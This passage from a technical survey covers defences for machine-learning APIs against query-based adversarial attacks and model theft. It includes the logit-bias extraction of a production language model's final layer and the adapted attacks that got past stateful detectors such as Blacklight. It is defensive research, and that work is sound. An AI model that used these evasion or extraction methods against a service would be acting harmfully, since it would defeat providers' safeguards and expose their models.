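Hiding all but the top score made the attack need about four times as many queries, and hiding that score as well multiplied the number by another 54. Later attacks narrowed the gap. In tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, RayS needed 328 queries for an untargeted attack on a ResNet-50 using only labels. The Square Attack, which uses scores, needed a median of 11 on the same type of network, so RayS needed about 30 times as many. Part of that difference comes from the limit on the change to the image, which was 0.05 for the Square Attack and about 0.03 for RayS. HopSkipJump, which also uses only labels, needed 3,591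 queries, more than 300 times as many as the Square Attack. A provider that withholds scores should plan for attackers to use RayS, and so for withholding to multiply the number of queries by 30 or less.

Customers lose more when a service returns only labels, because they can no longer set their own threshold, send doubtful cases to a person or combine the model's confidence score with other evidence. A fraud team probably needs these options, although a photo app can do without them.

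Rounding the scores is a compromise that hides some detail from attackers, and most customers would never notice the missing digits. Suppose a service rounds to the nearest 0.01 and one step of an attack lowers the true score by 0.001. If the true score is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding points, the displayed score changes only one time in ten, and the attacker learns nothing from the other nine steps. When the model is very confident about an image, the attacker may see no change for a long time, since every score above 0.995 appears as 1.00.

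An attacker can respond with larger steps, though. *FlipJev* found short pieces of text that changed the model's answers when added to many different documents, even though the service rounded its probabilities to 0.01. Rounding is also less effective when answers are randomised. If the random variation is about as large as a rounding step, the average of many rounded answers comes close to the unrounded score, so an attacker who is already averaging to remove the noise also removes most of the effect of rounding.

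### A case where providers changed their outputs

Language models can reveal more because they score every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. At the start of 2024, OpenAI's service showed customers the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let them make chosen tokens more or less likely by adding a bias to their scores. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) combined these features to reconstruct the model's full list of scores for a prompt, then used many such lists to recover the model's final layer.

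This works because the final layer turns a few thousand internal numbers into scores for a much larger vocabulary. If the model has $h$ internal numbers at that point, at most $h$ of the lists of scores an attacker collects are linearly independent, however many they collect. Counting the independent lists reveals $h$, which indicates the model's size, and the lists determine the layer up to a change of coordinates.

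For OpenAI's ada, a small model since withdrawn, finding $h$ cost \$1 and recovering the layer cost \$4. For babbage, the costs were \$2 and \$12. Finding $h$ for two versions of GPT-3.5 cost \$200 and \$800. Carlini and colleagues did not extract the full layers of these two models, but estimated that doing so would cost \$2,000 and \$8,000. OpenAI confirmed the values of $h$.

Price barely limited the number of queries an attacker could send to ada, since a dollar paid for up to two million very short ones. Under a cap of 100 queries a day, sending that many would have taken 20,000 account-days. But no provider could impose that cap on software developers, who routinely send thousands of queries a day.

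Changing the outputs was more practical, and both OpenAI and Google did so after Carlini and colleagues warned them. Their paper says the changes prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The best attack needed 0.25 queries for each score it reconstructed when it could see five log-probabilities, and 3.7, about 15 times as many, when it could see none. Removing the bias feature would stop this attack, but some customers use the feature to keep a model's output within a fixed format. A list of forbidden tokens would preserve part of that use. Letting customers use log-probabilities or the bias feature, but not both in the same query, would make the attack about ten times as expensive by the paper's estimate.

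Carlini and colleagues were more doubtful about limiting how many biased queries a customer may send for one prompt. The provider would have to store every query. To stop attackers from spreading the work over many accounts, it would also have to pool all its customers' records, which would put their privacy at risk.

The attack recovered one layer, with no immediate practical consequences, and the researchers saw no obvious way to extend it to the others. These changes do little to prevent someone from training a new model on a language model's ordinary written answers, because doing so requires neither feature.

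### A puzzle before each answer

A provider can also require computation from users instead of money. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) make each user solve a puzzle before reading an answer. The server sends a string of characters, and the user's computer has to find an ending that makes a cryptographic function of the whole string start with $k$ zero bits. The best known method is trial and error, which takes $2^k$ attempts on average, so each extra zero bit doubles the expected work. The server can check a solution with a single calculation. Puzzles with 20 zero bits usually took less than a second to solve, and those with 28 took several minutes.

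If every puzzle were equally hard, the defence would act like a small fee. If each took one second, a customer who sends 20 queries a day would hardly notice, and the 400,000 queries in the earlier example would take 111 hours of processor time. At five cents an hour, renting the processor would add less than \$6 to the \$600 in fees. Opening more accounts doesn't reduce this work, but the attacker can split it among many processors.

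Dziedzic and colleagues therefore made the puzzles harder for suspicious users. The provider trains 50 or 250 separate models, called teachers, and measures how much they disagree about each query. More disagreement suggests that the answer reveals more about the training data. The server adds up these estimates for each user and compares the total with that of an ordinary customer who has sent the same number of queries. The computing time needed to solve a puzzle grows exponentially with the difference.

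They tested this against attackers trying to copy a model. The table gives the total time for all queries to a CIFAR-10 model that was 95.6% accurate.

| Sender | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% |
| Copier with images of the same kind | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |
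| Copier with photographs of other things | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
| Copier with computer-generated images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

The puzzles slowed the copier that sent photographs of other things by a factor of about 170. They slowed an ordinary customer by less than a quarter, and the most successful copier by less than a quarter too, because its queries looked just like a customer's. That copier needs a good supply of suitable images, including as many unlabelled ones as it sends to the service. Even a day of computing costs little compared with building the original model.

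An honest customer with unusual data might be given puzzles as hard as an attacker's. The tests covered only customers who send images like those in the training set. A zoo using a classifier trained mostly on pets could easily send images on which the teachers disagree, and it would then get the harder puzzles.

Dziedzic and colleagues did not test the puzzles against searches for adversarial examples. Images close to a decision boundary probably make the teachers disagree too, so the puzzles should get harder during such a search, but an attack of about 100 queries may end before the total that sets the difficulty has grown much. An attacker can also keep each account's total low by spreading queries over many accounts. The researchers suggest setting the difficulty from each query alone, so that extra accounts would not make the puzzles easier, but they left building and testing this to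 future work.

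## Tracking queries to recognise an attack in progress

A cap limits the number of queries regardless of their content, but the content can reveal an attack. An attacker using the Square Attack or a boundary walk sends many slightly different versions of one picture, which honest customers rarely do. Stateful detection keeps a record of past queries and flags new ones that fit this pattern.

Most detectors work in the same way. The server turns each incoming image into a fingerprint, a short list of numbers or codes that changes little when the image changes little. It compares the fingerprint with those it has stored, then stores the new one. If the closest match passes a similarity threshold, the server flags the query. It can then reject the query, close the account, or return the answer it gave to the earlier query.

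### A separate record for each account

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed what they believed was the first detector of this kind for adversarial examples. Its fingerprints come from an encoder, a small neural network that turns a CIFAR-10 image into 256 numbers. They trained the encoder on pairs of images to minimise

$$\|e_i-e_p\|^2+\max\big(0,\;m^2-\|e_j-e_n\|^2\big).$$

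Here $e_i$ and $e_p$ are the encodings of an image and an altered copy of it, for example a rotated or brightened one, and $e_j$ and $e_n$ are the encodings of two different images. The first term pulls the encodings of copies together, and the second pushes the encodings of different images at least $m$ apart. A slight rotation changes many pixel values at once, so comparing raw pixels, though simpler, could miss altered copies. It would also require the server to store its customers' pictures.

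For each new query $x$, the server finds the $k$ most similar past queries $x_1,\dots,x_k$ from the same account and averages their distances:

$$\bar d(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|E(x)-E(x_i)\| .$$

The detector flags the query if this average is below a threshold. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training images if someone sent them all in random order. A larger $k$ allowed a higher threshold, which catches more attacks, but the gain levelled off at about $k=50$. The detector also can't flag anything until it has $k$ past queries to compare, so they chose $k=50$.

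After each flag, the server closes the account and clears its query record, so the attacker needs a new account to continue. In tests with targeted, label-only attacks, the Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 flags, while natural evolution strategies took 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. The detector needs 50 past queries before it can flag one, and it starts again from nothing after each flag, so it can flag at most one query in 51. It flagged both attacks at almost exactly that rate.

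Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the detector and disguised their queries. The best disguised attack succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 flags on average. It triggered only 12 against a simpler detector that compared pixels instead of encodings.

This design is weaker against faster attacks, which need fewer accounts. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) ran six standard attacks against it on CIFAR-10, without disguising the queries, and needed between 2 and 21 accounts for each success. The Square Attack needed two accounts and 67 queries. About 50 of those queries were used to identify the type of defence, so the attack itself took fewer queries, on average, than the detector needs before it can flag anything.

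Closing an account is also a harsh response to a false alarm. If the detector wrongly flags one query in 1,000, a customer who sends 1,000 queries has a 63% chance of losing the account. The real risk would be lower for most customers, because a short record holds fewer pictures that a new query could match. Chen and colleagues still accept that a practical service may need a lower rate of false alarms.

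### One record for all accounts

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, compare each query with the past queries of every customer, so opening another account doesn't help the attacker. To search such a large record quickly, Blacklight uses hashes, short codes that a cryptographic function computes from a piece of data. Any change to the data gives an unrelated code, so a hash of the whole image would be useless for finding near copies. Blacklight hashes many small pieces of the image instead:

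1. It rounds each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, to steps of 50, so that most faint changes disappear.
2. It lays the values out in a row and slides a window along them, one place at a time. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a window of 20 gives 3,053 overlapping pieces.
3. It hashes each piece together with a secret random value.
4. It keeps the 50 highest hashes as the fingerprint.

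Changing one pixel value by enough to survive the rounding alters at most 20 of the 3,053 pieces, and on average only a third of one hash in the fingerprint. Blacklight flags a query if it shares more than 25 of its 50 hashes with any stored fingerprint. Let $N$ be the number of pieces, $D$ the number that differ between two images, $S$ the size of the fingerprint and $T$ the threshold. Li, Shan and colleagues proved that the chance of a flag is at most

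$$\sum_{j=T+1}^{\min(S,\,N-D)}\binom{N-D}{j}\binom{D}{S-j}\Big/\binom{N}{S},$$

which is the chance of picking more than $T$ unchanged pieces in $S$ random picks. If a tenth of the pieces differ, about 45 of the 50 hashes match. If 70% differ, only about 15 match and a flag is very unlikely. An attacker who knows the design still can't compute the fingerprints without the secret value.

Blacklight rejects a flagged query but leaves the account open, so a wrongly flagged customer loses only one answer. An attacker also loses only one answer per flagged query, so this response works only if the detector catches nearly every query in the attack. The table compares Blacklight with the 2019 detector on CIFAR-10. The success rates are for an attacker who continues after being flagged, for up to 100,000 queries. ECO is a score-based search attack.

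| Attack | 2019 detector, first flag at query | 2019 detector, queries flagged | 2019 detector, attack succeeds | Blacklight, first flag at query | Blacklight, queries flagged | Blacklight, attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural evolution strategies, scores | 52 | 1.8% | 97% | 2 | 98.4% | 0% |
| Natural evolution strategies, labels | 52 | 1.3% | 85% | 2 | 98.4% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 54 | 1.0% | 82% | 28 | 68.8% | 0% |
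| ECO | 53 | 1.8% | 78% | 2 | 99.6% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 52 | 1.7% | 100% | 6 | 96.4% | 0% |

The results on ImageNet were similar. Blacklight first flagged the Boundary Attack after 48 queries and the other attacks after two to seven. Li, Shan and colleagues also simulated an ideal attacker who learned the exact gradient from every answer. One such attack needed only about three queries on average, and Blacklight still detected it 81% of the time.

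A shared record makes false alarms harder to avoid, because the server compares each honest query with everyone else's. If two unrelated images match with probability $p$ and the record holds $n$ images, the chance of a false alarm is

$$1-(1-p)^n\approx np .$$

To keep the chance of a false match at 0.1% per query with a million stored images, the probability $p$ that two unrelated images match has to be about one in a billion. If the system compares each query only with 1,000 stored images from the same account, one in a million is enough. Some false matches are unavoidable. If two customers upload the same news photograph, the two uploads have identical fingerprints, and no threshold can distinguish this from an attacker repeating a query.

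The choice therefore depends largely on how hard it is to open accounts. If a provider checks each customer's identity, records for each account may be enough against slower attacks, and they cause fewer false alarms than a shared record. A service that anyone can join with an e-mail address needs the shared record.

### Catching attacks without flagging customers

A more sensitive detector catches more attacks but also flags more legitimate queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives limits on how well any detector of this type can perform.

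They start with a simple model. An image is a list of $d$ numbers, and the detector rounds each one to the nearest whole number. It flags a query if the rounded list is identical to a stored one. Each honest image lies near its own grid point, and a share $\alpha$ of them round to the wrong point, which counts as a false alarm. The attacker takes an image that is already in the record and adds random noise with standard deviation $\beta$ to every number. For an image exactly on its grid point, the chance that the noise leaves the rounded list unchanged is

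$$q=\big(2\Phi(0.5/\beta)-1\big)^d ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share of attack queries that the detector catches is then at most

$$1-(1-q)(1-\alpha)=q+\alpha(1-q).$$

This version corrects an error in the published formula. The formula uses the chance that the noise changes every rounded number, but the proof requires the chance that it changes at least one. The published limit is still true, but for an image of realistic size it allows almost 100% detection, so it is barely informative.

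With grid points spaced 1 apart, 3,072 numbers and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the corrected limit is 99.8% for noise of 0.10, 91% for 0.12 and 7% for 0.15. A provider could use a coarser grid to catch noisier queries, but then more images from honest users would share a grid point.

A second theorem covers detectors with a continuous fingerprint. Suppose that the distance between two fingerprints is always between $K_L$ and $K_U$ times the distance between the images, and that honest images are $M$ apart on average. If $\delta$ is the attacker's noise,

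$$\text{detection rate}\le\Pr\Big[\|\delta\|\le\frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha}\Big].$$

This limit falls well below 100% only when the attack's queries are about as far apart as unrelated photographs. It shows the direction of the trade-off but doesn't give a provider a useful number.

Hooda and colleagues tested the fingerprints of Blacklight and of PIHA, a later detector that blurs each image and hashes the texture of small blocks, on a million images from each of two collections. Catching more attack queries always meant flagging more legitimate ones. On ImageNet, both detectors did poorly once the noise in the attack queries exceeded 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. More widely spaced queries were harder to detect, but they also gave the attacker a worse estimate of the gradient.

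When attacks are rare, even a low false alarm rate can flag more honest queries than malicious ones. Feng and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of 0.2% for Blacklight on about a million small photographs. At that rate, a service with a million honest queries a day would wrongly reject 2,000 of them, while an attack might add a few hundred queries. A more sensitive setting raised the rate to 0.9%, or 9,000 honest queries a day.

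### Memory and resets

Storing fingerprints costs little. The 2019 detector stores 512 bytes per query. Chen and colleagues considered a customer who sent 1,800 queries a minute, the limit for Google's image service at the time, for 100 hours. That customer's record would take up 5.5 gigabytes and cost the provider about 14 cents a month to store. A Blacklight fingerprint takes 1,600 bytes, so a million of them fit in about two gigabytes.

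The 2019 detector compares each new query with every stored one, so its search time grows with the number of stored queries. Blacklight instead looks up each hash in a table, which takes about the same few milliseconds whether the table holds 1,000 fingerprints or 100,000. Directly comparing one ImageNet photograph with a million others took 23 minutes on the researchers' server.

The provider still has to clear the record eventually, and a patient attacker can wait for that. Blacklight clears its record every day or two and picks a new secret value. Li, Shan and colleagues simulated an attacker who stops at each rejection and resumes after the next reset. With daily resets, the fastest of five targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 would have taken about three years (1,092 days) and the slowest 180 years.

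That attack needed 1,125 queries, so the attacker was getting about one useful answer a day. The delay therefore depends almost entirely on how many queries an attack needs. At that rate, the Square Attack's average of 134 queries against an undefended ResNet-50 would take four and a half months, and its median of 11 queries would take eleven days. These figures are for untargeted attacks, which are easier than targeted ones. Keeping records for a month would make both delays about thirty times as long, but the record would hold thirty times as many fingerprints, and by the formula above, false alarms would rise by about the same factor.

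### Newer signals

Similarity between queries is a poor sign of an attack when a service's honest customers also send similar pictures, such as frames from a security camera. Recent detectors therefore look for other signs of an attacker's search, or use a better measure of similarity.

*On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, a 2026 evaluation of recent detectors by Ali, Azad and colleagues, describes GWAD, a 2025 detector that takes the difference between each query and the next and measures how closely successive differences point in the same direction. A classifier then examines a histogram of these measurements, which tends to have a characteristic shape for each type of attack. GWAD worked best with histograms of 256 queries, more than many attacks now need in total.

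*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, QPA, that links each new query to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough. An attack produces a large connected tree, because the attacker tries many variations of one image, moves to a better one and tries variations of that. Queries from honest users mostly stay separate. QPA scores each connected group by adding up the similarities along its links, and a statistical test picks out groups with unusually high scores. A neural network trained on the shapes of such groups then identifies which ones are attacks.

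In tests on four sets of images, QPA flagged 96% of attack queries and 0.04% of benign ones, while Blacklight flagged 71% and 0.77%. Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from one test on handwritten digits, and its false-alarm rate was 0.14% or less in all the others. QPA is slower to react because a group of queries takes time to form. Its first flag came after about 20 queries on average, compared with five for Blacklight.

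AdvQDet improves the encoder by training CLIP, a widely used image network, to give an image and its adversarially altered copies similar encodings. It typically flags an attack by the third query. It then returns the answer it stored for the most similar past query, so the attacker learns nothing new and the customer still gets a reply.

That reply is wrong if the two images belong to different classes. Ali and colleagues measured how often AdvQDet matched a traffic sign with a sign of another class. At the looser of two thresholds, it did so for 91% of speed-limit-30 signs and 99.5% of speed-limit-80 signs. At the stricter threshold, the figures were 32% and 73%. A service that read road signs could therefore report the wrong speed limit. Stop signs, which look less like the others, were falsely matched 16% of the time at the looser threshold and 0.5% at the stricter one.

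Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, add the sequence of scores. Their detector first collects groups of similar queries, using a looser test of similarity than Blacklight's. For each group of at least 15, it takes the scores for the class that the model gave the first image and applies the Ljung–Box test, which computes

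$$Q=n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{r_k^2}{n-k}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of queries, $r_k$ is the correlation between scores that are $k$ queries apart, and $h$ is the largest gap considered. During an attack, each query builds on the last and the score drifts towards the decision boundary, which makes $Q$ large. The scores for camera frames mostly vary without a pattern. The detector flags a group if a $Q$ that large would arise by chance less than 2.5% of the time. The provider can use this test even if it returns only labels, because its server still computes the scores.

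Lee and colleagues tested their detector and Blacklight on 100 sequences of camera frames. With its usual settings on ImageNet, Blacklight wrongly flagged 96 of them, while the new detector flagged none. Both detected all 100 attack sequences, but Blacklight detected only 41 after it was tuned to stop the false alarms. A camera that watches a ship slowly approach would probably also produce a trend in the scores, so the new detector may raise more false alarms in practice.

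The table gathers the figures for speed and false alarms. They come from different tests, except that Blacklight, PIHA and QPA share one.

| Detector | What it looks for | First flag, in queries | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2019 | 50 similar queries from one account | 52–54 | 0.1%, set in advance |
| Blacklight | shared hashes | 5.1 | 0.77% |
| PIHA | shared texture hashes | 5.0 | 0.17% |
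| QPA | large groups of related queries | 20.2 | 0.04% |
| AdvQDet | similar encodings | 3 | 0.5–73% on traffic signs, stricter threshold |
| Lee and colleagues, 2026 | similar queries with a trend in scores | 20 on CIFAR-10, 45 on ImageNet | 0% and 6% of flagged queries |

Detectors that wait for a pattern raise fewer false alarms, but they can't stop an attack that takes only ten queries. A provider could use both kinds, returning a stored answer at the first close match and taking stronger action only once a pattern appears.

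Stateful detection also exists for malware. One system treats a program's bytes as an image, encodes it and compares it with the 11 nearest past queries from the same account. But in tests by Feng and colleagues, a fast label-only attack called SurFree evaded it 91% of the time without adaptation. On text, Blacklight cut the success rate of an attack that swaps words for synonyms from 100% to 0%. An adapted attack raised the rate to 78%, though it changed a fifth of the words on average.

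### Attackers who know about the tracking

An attacker can learn something from every rejection about what the detector counts as similar. Feng and colleagues built attacks that use this information and defeated all four detectors they tested. Blacklight had stopped the standard version of every attack in the table, but the adapted versions did much better. The query counts include the queries used to learn about the detector.

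| Adapted attack on Blacklight | CIFAR-10, success | CIFAR-10, queries | ImageNet, success | ImageNet, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural evolution strategies | 99% | 1,540 | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square Attack | 93% | 218 | 84% | 173 |
| HopSkipJump | 82% | 1,615 | 50% | 27,620 |
| QEBA, a variant of HopSkipJump | 98% | 1,294 | 50% | 37,924 |
| SurFree | 81% | 145 | 93% | 1,006 |
| Boundary Attack | 98% | 3,302 | 38% | 4,262 |

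The detector made attacks only slightly more expensive. At commercial prices of \$1 to \$1.50 per thousand queries, the extra queries cost from under a dollar to about \$18 per adversarial example. The more sensitive setting raised false alarms to 0.9%, but every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. With Blacklight and PIHA running together, attack success rates were still 63% to 95%.

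Hiding the detector's decisions might help. Chen and colleagues suggest delaying the closure of an account so that the attacker can't tell which query triggered it. Another option is to answer flagged queries with random labels, but Feng and colleagues point out that this could misclassify an unaltered image.

Researchers designed the next detectors to counter these attacks. Li, Zhang and colleagues report that the adapted attacks succeeded 4.08% of the time against QPA, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight. The designers of GWAD and AdvQDet reported a 0% success rate against their own detectors.

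Ali and colleagues retested all three and found weaknesses in each. GWAD failed against the unadapted Square Attack. At an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05, the attack succeeded on more than 99% of images, and GWAD flagged 0.7% of the attack's queries. GWAD's designers had set their limit in the $\ell_2$ norm, and most of these images exceeded it. But at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.01, 63.7% of images were both misclassified and within the designers' $\ell_2$ limit.

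QPA also did worse under an $\ell_\infty$ limit. The ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 32.5% of ImageNet photographs, even though QPA flagged 98% of its queries. Most of these successes probably came in the first dozen or so queries, before QPA had enough queries to judge as a group. A strengthened version of the attack succeeded on 67.5% within five runs.

AdvQDet held up best. The ordinary Square Attack succeeded on only 4.5% of 200 photographs, each time with its first query, which no tracking could have prevented. A new attack designed to escape detection succeeded on 21% in one run of up to 700 queries and on 39% over ten runs, with the limit still at 0.05. Ali and colleagues then raised the limit in two steps to 0.09, and after 22 runs the total reached 75.5%. This total includes the images on which the attack had already succeeded at lower limits, so it isn't the success rate of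 a single attack at 0.09. It also depends on the provider clearing its record between runs. With daily resets, 22 runs would take about three weeks.

The 2026 detector by Lee and colleagues has not yet had as hard a test. They tried two of the adapted attacks from 2023 on it, using 20 images from each dataset, and neither ever got past its first stage. But the same two attacks also failed every time against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had measured success rates of 82% and 98%, so the attacks in the new test were evidently much weaker than the originals.

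### Combining tracking with random answers

Ali and colleagues then added random input transformation, a kind of defence described earlier. The server randomly cropped each image and resized it, while AdvQDet tracked the queries as before. The next table shows the new attack's cumulative success on the same 200 photographs.

| Runs so far | Limit on changes | AdvQDet alone | AdvQDet with random cropping |
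|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 21.0% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 34.5% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| 16 | 0.07 | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| 22 | 0.09 | 75.5% | 49.0% |

Cropping lowered the final success rate by 26.5 percentage points. The detector also flagged 68% of queries instead of 53%, because cropping interfered with how this attack disguised them. Part of the gain may therefore disappear against an attack that disguises its queries differently. When Ali and colleagues gave the attacker a larger query budget and adjusted the attack to the cropping, success in a single run at 0.05 rose from 11% to 17%.

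There is also a more general reason to expect the two defences to reinforce each other. An attacker averages out random answers by repeating queries, and repeated queries are exactly what tracking catches. Suppose that an attack needs $N$ useful answers, that randomness multiplies this number by $r$, and that the detector rejects a share $c$ of the attacker's queries. The attacker then has to send about

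$$\frac{rN}{1-c}$$

queries. Take the Square Attack's 134 queries, the factor of 40 from the earlier example with five members drawn from ten, and a detector that rejects 95% of the attack. Randomness alone raises the total to 5,360 queries and tracking alone to 2,680, but together they raise it to about 107,000. For an attacker who gets one useful answer per daily reset, the wait grows from four and a half months to almost 15 years.

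The real gain is probably smaller, because the attacker can respond to both defences at once by taking larger steps, which help against noise up to a point and also make the queries harder to match. Neither defence does much to hinder an attack that succeeds with its first few queries.

Returning stored answers works well with random subset serving, because near copies of an image no longer get new random draws. The drawback is the kind of error that AdvQDet made with traffic signs.

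Randomised defences can also interfere with detection, because random answers hide the trend in the scores that the detector of Lee and colleagues relies on. A provider that adds noise to the scores can run the detector on the original scores instead. With random subset serving there is no single original score, so the server would have to run one fixed member on every query that looks suspicious, which takes some extra computation.

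Neither defence protects much against adversarial examples transferred from a substitute model. Chen and colleagues therefore combined their detector with a model trained on adversarial examples made for several other models. This cut the success rate of a one-step transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, about the same as the new model's ordinary error rate of 14.6%. The original model's error rate was 7.8%, so customers would see almost twice as many mistakes. A provider that already runs an ensemble may get some of this protection without the loss of accuracy.

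## Protecting a model from being copied

In model extraction, the attacker wants the substitute model itself, to sell it or to stop paying for queries. Researchers call this distillation when the target is a language model. Most of the defences described so far do little against extraction. The attacker sends thousands of different inputs, usually once each, so a detector that looks for near-identical queries will find few.

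Random answers don't help much either. Suppose that a randomly drawn member $k$ answers each query with a score $f_k(x)$, and that the attacker trains a copy $c$ to minimise the squared error. For any input, the expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}_k\big[(c(x)-f_k(x))^2\big]=\big(c(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}_k\big[f_k(x)\big],$$

where $\bar f$ is the average of all the members. The copy can't affect the last term, so training pulls it towards the average. Disagreement between members only adds noise, which a larger training set smooths out. The average is also usually the best model the provider has, as it was in Vo's CIFAR-10 tests.

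### How many answers a copy needs

Copying a model is ordinary supervised learning with the provider's answers as the labels. Researchers measure the copy's accuracy on the task or its agreement with the original, which is the share of test inputs that both models label the same way. These measures can differ, because two models that are each 90% accurate agree on only 80% of inputs if they make their mistakes on different ones.

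In *DiMEx*, Thesia and Suthar (2026) measured agreement for several methods of choosing the inputs. The table shows three of these methods, used to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Source of the queries | Labels only: 2,000 queries | 10,000 | 100,000 | With scores: 2,000 queries | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public photographs | 35.4% | 55.2% | 79.2% | 41.2% | 62.1% | 83.5% |
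| Image generator trained during the attack | 25.1% | 62.3% | 85.2% | 33.5% | 70.4% | 87.8% |
| Ready-made image generator (DiMEx) | 41.5% | 68.9% | 83.1% | 58.3% | 79.4% | 88.5% |

A generator that the attacker trains from scratch produces noise at first, which wastes the early queries. DiMEx uses Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, so even its first queries look like natural pictures. Withholding the scores reduced DiMEx's agreement by 17 points at 2,000 queries but only 5 at 100,000, so it mainly delays an attacker who is willing to send many queries.

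A theorem in *OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models while their owners keep control, turns this into a cap. To prevent a copy with error below $\varepsilon$, except with probability $\delta$, the provider must keep the number of answers below

$$N < c\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $d$ measures the complexity of the model and $c$ is a constant. Preventing even a rough copy, with 10% error, takes a cap four times lower than preventing one with 5% error. The cap applies to everything one attacker collects, across all their accounts. For a large network $d$ is enormous, so the formula is useful for the trade-off it describes and less so for setting an actual limit. In the proof-of-work tests described earlier, a few thousand suitable images were enough for a good copy.

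Attackers can also choose their inputs more carefully. *Army of Thieves* trains several copies instead of one and uses them together to select the most informative inputs to send.

A language model's written answers alone can be used to train another model. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-$K$ Censored API Access* (2026) cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, whose developers showed that another model can gain reasoning ability by training on its written reasoning steps. This requires no scores, though a provider could make it harder by showing customers only a summary of the reasoning.

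### Members that disagree on unusual inputs

Early defences relied on attackers lacking suitable data. Kariyappa (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, observed that every extraction attack then known used inputs unlike the training data. The defence deliberately gives wrong answers to such inputs, which lowered the copy's accuracy by up to 40% while reducing accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%.

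Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2021), in *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models*, got a similar effect without falsifying any answers. They train $N$ members to agree on normal images and disagree on everything else, by minimising

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_i(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\log\sum_{a<b}\exp\Big(\cos\big(f_a(\tilde x),f_b(\tilde x)\big)\Big).$$

Here $x$ is a training image with label $y$, and $\tilde x$ is an unlabelled image from an unrelated collection. The cosine is 1 when two members give the same probabilities and 0 when they assign probability to entirely different classes. The exponential makes the most similar pair of members contribute most to the penalty.

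Only one member answers each query, and the image determines which one. A small separate network, trained on a secret task such as reading house numbers, classifies the image. Its label and coarsely rounded confidence give one of 20 values, which determines which of the five members answers. A slightly shifted or brightened image usually gets the same value, so an attacker can't easily collect all five members' answers about one picture, which was possible with the cryptographic function described earlier.

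The table gives results for an attacker who sends up to 50,000 images from another collection and sees the scores. The ordinary ensemble has the same number of members but is trained without the diversity term. In the last column, the attacker sends five altered versions of each image and averages the answers.

| Dataset | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of diverse ensemble | Copy of one model | Copy of ordinary ensemble | Copy of diverse ensemble | Copy of diverse ensemble, averaged answers |
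|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 99.5% | 90.2% | 88.0% | 51.3% | 72.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 91.0% | 91.0% | 34.8% | 30.1% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 94.4% | 85.4% | 84.3% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.9% | 74.8% | 53.0% | 50.4% | 41.2% | 51.0% |
| Flowers-17 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 69.9% | 54.8% | 30.2% | 54.8% |

Switching between ordinary members barely hindered the attacker, except on the flowers dataset, as the formula for the squared error suggests. The members have to disagree strongly on the attacker's inputs, and only the special training achieves that. When both defences were equally accurate for honest users, the diverse ensemble also beat the 2019 deliberate-misinformation defence on four of the five datasets. On CIFAR-10, for example, copies were 68.5% accurate with the ensemble and 77.2% with the 2019 defence.

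The protection is much weaker against an attacker who uses the best available method. Averaging undid over 80% of the defence's effect on CIFAR-100 and more than half of it on the flowers and digits, but it needs five times as many queries. Another attack starts from a few genuine images of the right kind and alters them. On Fashion-MNIST, its copy was 73.3% accurate when the target was a single model and 72.3% when it was the ensemble, so the defence had little effect. This copy was twice as accurate as the one in the table.

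The defence lowered the accuracy of the best copy these attacks produced from 90.2% to 79.0% on MNIST, from 85.4% to 68.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.9% to 54.8% on the flowers dataset. It lowered accuracy by only two points on CIFAR-100 and made no difference on Fashion-MNIST. The headline result, a drop of up to 39.7 points, holds only for a copier who sends unrelated images and doesn't adapt to the defence.

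On CIFAR-100, returning only labels reduced the copy's accuracy more than the ensemble did. On its own, it cut accuracy from 53.0% to 28.5%, and adding the ensemble lowered it to 24.7%. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble reduced accuracy more, and the two defences together lowered it from 85.4% to 55.0%.

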